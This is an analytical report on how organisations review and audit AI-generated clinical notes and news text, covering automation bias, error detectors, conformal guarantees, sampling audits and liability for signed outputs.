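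Studies of actual use suggest that AI drafts save little time, if any. Researchers at NYU found that drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, though reviewing the drafts could offset this saving, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found that in real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

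The Dartmouth estimate assumes that clinicians send only the reply they would have written themselves, but the oncologists in the GPT-4 study kept most of the draft's content. Reviewers save the most time by accepting a draft unchanged, so pressure to save time also pushes them to check less.

### A book with 26 bad quotations

Book publishing allows much more time for review than a clinic or a daily newspaper. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before it came out in May 2026. Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up under scrutiny. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

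A New York Times reporter exposed the problem within days of publication by asking for the source of one quotation. Rosenbaum first acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", according to the Times report, which the Miami Herald reprinted. He had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

Rosenbaum says that he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read well. He also says that AI changed some genuine quotations while refining the text. He is defending his own work, but his account is plausible. To verify the quotation attributed to Swisher, someone had to look up the original or ask her, as Rosenbaum did for the new edition, because further editing of the prose would not have shown whether she said it.

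Errors also get through at newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used software to identify articles that were probably AI-generated, then checked 100 of them and 100 probably human-written articles by hand. Of the probable AI articles, 41% contained at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, compared with 5% of the others. All of these articles had been published, so any checks the newspapers made had not stopped the errors. Some articles may not have had an editor, and editors who read the others may not have known that AI wrote them.

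Experiments with journalists are scarce. In a very small one, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. An editor found six major errors in the scripts, four of which came from the AI. Many of the errors concerned quality, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, so the experiment did not really test fact-checking. But one journalist kept the odd phrase "training my own railings" and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing," which is a good example of automation bias.

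### Ways to help the reviewer

Human review can sometimes remove most errors. *For the record* cites research in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so its errors may be easier to spot than a language model's. The oncologists who edited GPT-4's drafts also made larger changes to the drafts they considered harmful.

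Telling reviewers where to look can help them. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* recommends paying particular attention to the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, which scribes left out most often. The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues suggests adding allergies, medicines and any physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone consultation. A short list like this takes little effort, but a reviewer who reads only the listed parts will miss errors elsewhere.

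Software can also mark the suspicious passages in each text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts red flags on sentences in a medical summary that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. In one example, it flagged 6 of the summary's 33 sentences and 6 of the 38 turns in the source conversation. The flagged passages included both unsupported sentences and both omissions, so the clinician could find all four problems by reading 12 passages.

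The researchers tried the flags in 75 reviews by three clinicians, who were also co-authors. The clinicians had to highlight important source sentences missing from the summary, then edit the summary. The researchers had used GPT-5 beforehand to label which omissions were real.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinicians or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
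| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own improvement, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance. Fewer than one in five of the blue flags marked a real omission, so clinicians had reason to disregard many of them. In GPT-5's check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Bedi and colleagues used an earlier version of the software in this test, and the current one may do better.

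Without flags, the three clinicians found only half of the omissions, even though they had the source in front of them, instructions to look for omissions, and more than 11 minutes per document. Their individual results varied widely, at 70%, 63% and 20%. When a hospital relies on a clinician's signature, the share of omissions caught therefore depends heavily on which clinician reviews the document.

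Another approach is to link each sentence of an output to the passage it came from. A clinician could then listen to the doctor naming the dose, and an editor could open a video at the right minute. This makes checking easier, which should reduce the temptation to defer to the software. But people have to use the links. The tool that produced the false Poilievre quotation linked to the speech, but the reporter relied on the tool's summary. Links also don't help reviewers find omissions, because an omission has no sentence to link from. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that another kind of extra information, explanations of AI decisions, does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

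Hospitals can also watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes clinicians leave unedited. A rise could also mean that the drafts have improved, so a hospital would need to check by comparing some of those notes with recordings or by planting errors as Biro and colleagues did.

### Who is liable for a signed text

Professional responsibility is clearer than legal liability. In England, clinicians are responsible for the accuracy of the record, though the trust may also be liable. In the United States, Guo and colleagues describe liability for AI-assisted notes as uncertain. The clinicians they interviewed nevertheless edited as if they would have to defend every line. One learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently.

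A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician did not take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Courts often consider what other competent clinicians would have done. A physician sued over a similar reply could therefore point out that 15 of the 20 physicians in the study missed the child's ketoacidosis. The patient's lawyer could answer that failing to read drafts carefully is not reasonable just because it is common. The same research could also be used against a hospital that knew how often reviewers miss errors and still relied on a signature as its only check.

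Rosenbaum took full responsibility for the false quotations, and the New York Times said its reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. A newspaper that prints a defamatory false quotation generally cannot escape liability by blaming the software. In the United States, however, a politician who sues must also prove that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A lawsuit over a generated quotation could therefore depend on whether printing it without checking the source was reckless or merely careless.

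## What practitioners do when they cannot check every output

Careful review takes minutes per text, and some organisations produce texts faster than anyone can review them. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business news site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Checking each for ten minutes would take an editor almost nine hours. Organisations in this position can restrict what the model writes, let software choose which outputs a person sees, or release the texts and look for errors afterwards, and many combine these methods.

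### Limiting what the model may write

A hospital can let a language model draft the account of a consultation but use a template to copy the riskiest details, such as the drug, dose and frequency, from the prescribing system. A prescription for 500 mg of amoxicillin would then appear in the note as 500 mg. The Associated Press's automated earnings stories also use templates to insert figures from data. But a template repeats whatever is in the record, so the note will be wrong if the doctor changes the dose aloud and forgets to update the prescription.

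A newsroom could use a program to copy quotations from the source article instead of letting the model write them, or to reject any output whose quoted words don't appear in the article. This would stop most invented quotations, but not real ones attributed to the wrong speaker. It also wouldn't help a reporter whose tool was never given the original speech.

Another restriction is to have the system write nothing when it has too little information. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an app from Careology in which cancer patients record symptoms, medicines and journal entries, and a language model summarises them for clinicians. Staff from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, tested it before launch and gave full marks to the cases in which there was no data and the system abstained.

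Limiting the model to the app's data caused a different problem. Some testers reported dosing errors because the model had not received the medication details they expected. Others marked summaries down as outdated because the summaries didn't show what period the data covered. A summary can be faithful to a restricted source and still mislead a clinician who assumes the source was complete.

Giving the model a small task doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Daily Beast, a US news site, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. An error still got through despite guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

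### Scoring an output and falling back to a template

After the model writes a text, a detector can score it. The organisation then releases the text, withholds it, replaces it with something safer or sends it to a person.

Facebook researchers proposed the replacement option for a system that answers weather questions (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019, *Generate, Filter, and Rank*). Several models each write candidate replies, a classifier rejects the unacceptable ones, and a ranking program picks the best of the rest. If the classifier rejects everything, the system can reply with "Here's your weather forecast" and a card showing the figures. This fallback is dull, but it shows the wrong temperature only if the data are wrong.

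| Top-ranked reply | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | 29.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong meaning | 8.2% | 0.75% |

However, the classifier also threw away about 27% of the grammatical replies. For about 12% of the requests, none of the models had written a grammatical reply, so ranking alone could not have produced a good one. These systems are long out of date. The classifier judged only grammar, so the fall in wrong meanings was a side effect, and Challa and colleagues warned that a grammar filter would not solve the accuracy problem.

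They found that a classifier trained on mistakes made by people learning English did badly on the models' replies, because the models made different mistakes, such as repeating "with". A detector therefore needs examples of errors from the system it will check. Facebook continued this work, and *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG* (Batra, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposed another way to train such classifiers.

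Few applications have as good a fallback for doubtful output as weather forecasting does. A news app can show an article's opening paragraph instead of a doubtful summary, and a patient portal can offer the doctor an empty reply box. A clinical note has no ready-made substitute, so a hospital that rejects a draft has to ask the clinician to write the note.

Careology used a language model from a different company to score 103 summaries, and staff then checked by hand all 23 that scored below the maximum for faithfulness. Many summaries got low marks for completeness, but inspection showed that this was mainly because they did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. Checking the low faithfulness scores could not reveal false statements in summaries to which the model had given the maximum score, but clinicians also reviewed summaries, which gave Careology another chance to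 find such errors.

The Washington Post uses a second language model to check the scripts of its personalised podcasts for accuracy, its head of product said in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025), but invented quotations still reached listeners.

### What triage catches in 1,000 outputs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A detector catches 80% of these and mistakenly flags 10% of the 950 good ones. People review the flagged outputs, and the rest are released unread. The table repeats the calculation for a better text generator that gets only 10 wrong.

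| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Good outputs flagged (false alarms) | 95 | 99 |
| All flagged outputs | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 30% | 7% |
| Outputs released unread | 865 | 893 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 10 | 2 |

If 50 of 1,000 generated texts are wrong, the detector lets reviewers read 135 texts instead of all 1,000, and those 135 include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. A random selection of 135 would include about seven on average.

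With 10 wrong outputs, reviewers still have to read 107 texts, and there are about 12 false alarms for every error caught. The detector is as good as before, but its flags are less informative because there are fewer errors to find and almost as many good texts to flag by mistake. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. Reviewers who open a dozen accurate notes in a row may well stop taking the flags seriously, and would then miss more errors.

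Reviewers also miss errors, so more faulty texts go out than the 10 among the 865. If reviewers catch 60% of the 40 faulty texts they see, they correct 24. The other 16 go out along with the 10 that the detector missed, so 26 of the original 50 faulty texts remain uncorrected after both checks.

Detectors of omissions are much weaker than the one in this example. In the scribe audit, 15.4% of notes had an omission, or 154 in 1,000. The detector by Fox and colleagues that asks a separate question about each expected fact (24.6% of omissions caught, 2.7% false alarms) would flag 61 notes, 38 of them correctly, and release 116 with omissions. Their one-step version (36.9% caught, 6.2% false alarms) would flag 109 notes, 57 of them correctly, and release 97 with omissions. A hospital would save a lot of reading but still let most of the omissions through. With real notes, both the detection rate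 and the false alarm rate would be higher.

### Choosing the threshold

A detector usually gives each output a score, and someone has to decide how suspicious a score must be before the software flags the text. The usual way is to take past outputs, have people label them right or wrong, and try out different thresholds. Here is an invented example with 500 notes, 25 of them wrong, and scores from 0 (no suspicion) to 1:

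| Flag scores of at least | Wrong notes caught, of 25 | Good notes flagged, of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 23 | 143 |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but requires more reading, as the table shows. A threshold of 0.5 gives roughly the 80% and 10% used above. A clinic with little time might choose 0.7, while one worried about wrong doses might choose 0.3 and accept that reviewers will read a third of all notes. The break-even rule can help a clinic choose by comparing the reading required with the harm from missed errors.

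Labeling takes more work than it seems to. Reviewers had to read 500 notes to find 25 wrong ones, and 25 is still too few to measure a detector's catch rate precisely. The detector caught 20 of them, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best overstates the detector's performance, because some of that threshold's success will be luck.

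Skipping the labels and relying on a detector's standard threshold is worse. Bedi and colleagues, who built the flagging system described earlier, tested existing detectors at their standard threshold of 0.5. They wanted no more than 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged fabrication, and the detectors exceeded that limit in five of seven tests. A score of 0.5 can mean different things for different detectors and kinds of text.

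### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods are statistical techniques that set a threshold with a safety margin, so that the result comes with a guarantee. Bedi and colleagues use one for fabrications that works like this:

1. People, or a strong language model, label the errors in *n* past documents.
2. The detector scores every sentence in them.
3. For each possible threshold, the software counts *k*, the number of documents with at least one error that the detector would not flag.
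4. It chooses the threshold with the fewest flags for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than α, the largest acceptable share of documents with an unflagged error.

Suppose a hospital wants α to be 1% and has labelled 999 notes. Then (*k* + 1) / 1,000 must be at most 0.01, so the detector can miss errors in at most nine of them. Adding 1 to *k* counts the next, unseen note as one where the detector misses an error. This matters little with 999 notes but a lot with a few dozen. With fewer than 99 labelled notes, the software can meet a 1% target only by flagging every sentence for review.

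The guarantee is that the next note has at most a 1% chance of containing an unflagged error, if it comes from the same mix of notes as the labelled ones. This holds for any text generator and even for a bad detector, but a bad detector has to flag more. In tests on doctor-patient conversations and hospital records, a good scoring model met a 15% target by flagging about 14% of summary sentences, while a small model that could run on a hospital's own computers had to flag all of them.

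The target α also needs to be chosen carefully, because if only 5% of notes contain an error, software that never flags anything already meets a 5% target.

For omissions, Bedi and colleagues set a different target of leaving no more than 15% of a document's omissions unmarked on average. The software met this target on long documents only by pointing the reader to between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, so many that a clinician might as well read the whole record. Even then, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one unmarked omission.

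### Holding back or deleting doubtful text

Another conformal method, *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024), releases only the outputs that score above a calibrated threshold and leaves the rest for experts. It guarantees that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the released texts will be wrong. A publisher may find this easier to use than a limit on missed errors across all texts, because it covers the texts that readers see.

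How many answers the method can release depends on the model. With a target error rate of 5% among released answers, it released about half of the correct trivia answers from Llama 2, a 2023 model that got roughly a quarter of the questions wrong. For 1,000 questions, that would mean releasing about 375 correct answers and up to 20 wrong ones, and holding back about 600, most of them correct. The method released almost nothing from an older, weaker model. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to set the threshold.

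Withholding entire texts is especially wasteful when they are long, because a good summary can be rejected over one doubtful sentence. When Bedi and colleagues tried this method on medical summaries with the same 15% target, it rejected between 28% and 84% of them, including many with no fabrication.

Deleting only the doubtful claims wastes less, but it can leave very little behind. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and gave the model the necessary reference material. At strict accuracy targets, many outputs were empty or contained nothing useful. The usual scoring method counts an empty text as fully accurate. In a clinical note, deleting a doubtful allergy could also turn a possible fabrication into an omission, which the next doctor would be less likely to notice.

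### Why the guarantee is only an average

A detector that guarantees a 1% error rate overall can still have a much higher rate for some kinds of patient. Suppose a clinic has 900 simple visits and 100 complicated ones, and the detector lets through errors in two simple notes and eight complicated ones. The overall rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, but the rate is 0.2% for simple visits and 8% for complicated ones. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) similarly criticize single-threshold methods because they can protect hard questions too little and easy ones too much. Their method varies the threshold with the question. A clinic could more simply set separate thresholds for simple and complicated visits, but it would need enough labelled notes of each kind.

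The guarantee also weakens when the inputs change. A hospital may open a clinic for patients who speak another language, or the vendor may update the scribe. Chen and colleagues simulated such a change by setting the threshold on text from GPT-4 and then applying it to text from smaller models. Accuracy fell below the guaranteed level, especially at strict targets and in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test texts with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples restored the guaranteed accuracy but left far more outputs empty.

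Thresholds for medical questions show the same weakness. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) deliberately set thresholds mostly on easy questions and tested them mostly on hard ones. Some risk groups got less protection than promised and others got more. Reweighting the labelled questions to resemble the new ones brought the results closer to the target. A hospital can reweight only if it notices the change and knows roughly what has changed, which is a reason to label a few new notes regularly and after every update. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds from their test set worked on notes from commercial scribes, so they had to set new ones.

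The guarantee covers only what the labels count as an error. Bedi and colleagues used labels from GPT-5 and compared the results with two clinicians' judgments. On a small set of consultation notes, the share of omissions left unmarked was 6.7% according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, so whether the method met its 15% target depended on whose judgment of what matters was correct.

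Gui and colleagues also tested their method on generated chest X-ray reports. To label the reports quickly, they used CheXbert, a program that records which of 14 findings a report mentions, and accepted a report if at least 12 of its 14 labels matched those of a radiologist's report. They acknowledged that this check could differ from human judgment.

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 970 generated reports with the X-rays themselves and accepted 39.4% of the reports. A score based on CheXbert's labels was no higher for the reports they accepted than for those they rejected. One reason is that a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change each count as one error. Another is that the original report is assumed to be correct, but the radiologists also rejected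 30 of the 97 original reports. The best of the 14 automatic scores, which is designed to count only clinically significant errors, agreed with the radiologists fairly well but not well enough to replace them. A hospital could therefore learn little about its patients' safety from a mathematically valid guarantee about CheXbert's labels.

### Notices and labels

Text that passes these checks, or is never checked, may reach the reader with a warning. The Washington Post's app advises podcast listeners to "verify information" against the source material. Chappell reports that its help page describes the product as an early beta, or unfinished trial version, and not a traditional editorial podcast.

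A notice advising listeners to check a podcast for errors is a poor substitute for checking each episode because the notice is always the same. Listeners learn that some episodes contain errors but not whether this one does. To check it themselves, they would have to read the articles that the podcast was meant to save them from reading. People who get generated answers about the news have the same problem, since checking one answer can take hours.

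A beta label adds only a warning that the publisher expects problems. The union that represents the Post's newsroom pointed out that the newspaper corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". The objection seems right for invented quotations, since calling the product a trial does not help the person misquoted.

Labelling text as machine-generated still has some value. Readers are entitled to know, and a patient who knows that an AI scribe drafted a letter has a reason to query a strange sentence in it. A specific warning, such as "The dose in this note differs from the recording", is more useful than a general one because it shows the clinician what to check, but the software can display it only if a detector has found the discrepancy.

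### Auditing a random sample

Reading some outputs after the fact is probably the oldest practice. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 people who built or studied text generation systems and a survey of another 61, conducted shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In the survey, 77% said they always or often examined generated texts by hand, but only 38% of those always or often used a formal method. One interviewee said "it just comes down to me reading a lot of samples" and choosing the system that seemed better. Automatic scores were always or often used by 85% of respondents, though only half of respondents considered them reliable.

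These survey results are historical and don't show how hospitals and newsrooms work today. Half of those surveyed worked only in academia, the sample was not representative, and many were comparing systems that the public would not use. Only 30% said they evaluated systems with users in live settings. But people can easily carry the habit of reading outputs until they have a good feeling about the system into work on a live product, and that habit produces no figure that anyone can check.

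Checking a random sample of outputs can put an upper limit on the error rate. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and at higher rates it would be smaller still.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong texts in 10,000 outputs. The audit identified none of them, because the 300 texts it sampled all seemed to be fine, and those are now the texts that least need attention.

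The 1% figure holds only if the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who catches 60% of errors and finds none in 300 outputs can rule out only error rates above about 1.7%, so about 170 in 10,000 texts could still be wrong.

The Davis pilot is an example of an audit in a working clinic. Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 physicians to rate about 20 draft notes, ten on each of two days. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. Despite repeated reminders, most physicians rated fewer than 20, and the project collected 356 ratings instead of around 620. If those 356 were a random sample, the 5.3% with a serious error would imply a true rate between about 3.4% and 8.2%, or between 260 and 620 of the 7,545 notes. The sample was not quite random, since the physicians were volunteers and some rated more notes than others. The hospital now wants to find out whether the vendor's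 data on editing track the physicians' ratings, because collecting those data takes up nobody's time. For technical reasons, however, the vendor could supply them for only 960 individual notes.

*Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, suggests that clinicians pick one note in 20, or one a day for a doctor with 20 daily patients, and write or dictate a short version of their own before looking at the AI draft. This should reveal omissions that a reader of the draft would overlook, and the draft can't influence what the clinician remembers. But clinicians at Davis did not keep up a form that took less than a minute, so many would probably soon stop doing this too.

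Someone who was not at the consultation can audit a note only if the recording or transcript still exists. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* notes that scribe vendors have no common standard for handling audio and transcripts. It calls for vendors to provide transcripts marked with times and speakers, and to report how many words their speech recognition gets wrong. A hospital that wants to audit notes should therefore settle what the vendor keeps, and for how long, before signing the contract.

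### Looking harder where errors are likely

An auditor who can read only 300 notes will find more errors by choosing those most likely to be wrong. In 2021, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues described the trade-off for researchers in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*. Random selection gives the least biased picture of a system, but selecting difficult or low-scoring cases can be more efficient. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends extra checks on first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations that involve relatives.

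Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, 1,000 from complicated visits and 9,000 from simple ones. If 5% of the notes from complicated visits and 0.5% of those from simple visits are wrong, the hospital has 95 wrong notes.

| | Complicated notes read | Simple notes read | Errors an auditor can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 300 | 30 | 270 | 2.9 |
| Weighted sample of 300 | 200 | 100 | 10.5 |

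The weighted sample finds more than three times as many errors for the same effort. Its raw error rate is 3.5% (10.5 in 300), well above the true rate of 0.95%, so the hospital must correct for how it chose the notes. Each complicated note in the sample represents five notes (1,000 ÷ 200), and each simple note represents 90 (9,000 ÷ 100). The corrected estimate is 10 × 5 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 wrong notes, which matches the true total.

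The correction works on average, but a single audit can be far off because each error found among the 100 simple notes adds 90 to the estimate. The method also depends on knowing where the risk lies. A hospital that stopped reading simple notes would not learn that an update had started to put invented allergies into them. For the same reason, an organisation with a detector should audit some of the outputs that the detector passed. In the triage example, about one in 87 of those was wrong, and reviewing only the flagged texts would miss these errors.

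### Reports, corrections and withdrawal

Readers and patients also find errors after release, which costs the organisation no money but damages its reputation. The reader who questioned the false Poilievre quotation had to use social media, so a visible address for reports would be an easy improvement. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests adding a few short questions about AI notes to the surveys that hospitals already send to patients. An absence of complaints, however, is only weak evidence that the outputs are accurate.

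Correcting the original text is often not enough. By the time someone finds a wrong diagnosis in a clinical note, a colleague may have copied it into a referral letter, and a summary tool may have repeated it from the letter. A false quotation in a personalised podcast is even harder to correct, because a publisher that does not keep every script cannot tell who heard it.

It also makes sense to check other outputs for the same mistake. A hospital that found a physical examination in the note of a telephone consultation could check that section in all its telephone notes. It could not narrow the search this way for allergies invented to fill inaudible answers unless the software recorded where the audio failed.

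Asgari and colleagues found that changing the prompt to remove one kind of error can create others. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests on labelled examples and set the detector's threshold again after each change. Careology did part of this when it fixed the faults clinicians had reported and planned a second round of testing before launch, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

If the errors continue, the organisation can withdraw the tool, as Apple temporarily did with its summaries of news alerts. The decision is easier to defend if the organisation has set a limit in advance. For example, a hospital could read 300 random notes a month and suspend its scribe if eight or more contained a serious error. If the true error rate were 1%, the hospital would suspend the scribe in only about one month in 100. At 4%, it would do so in more than nine months out of ten. At 2%, it would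 do so in only about a quarter of months, so the hospital could miss a doubling of the error rate for some time.

Suspending the scribe would stop new errors, but the notes clinicians had already signed would stay in the records, and the hospital would have to decide how many to reread.
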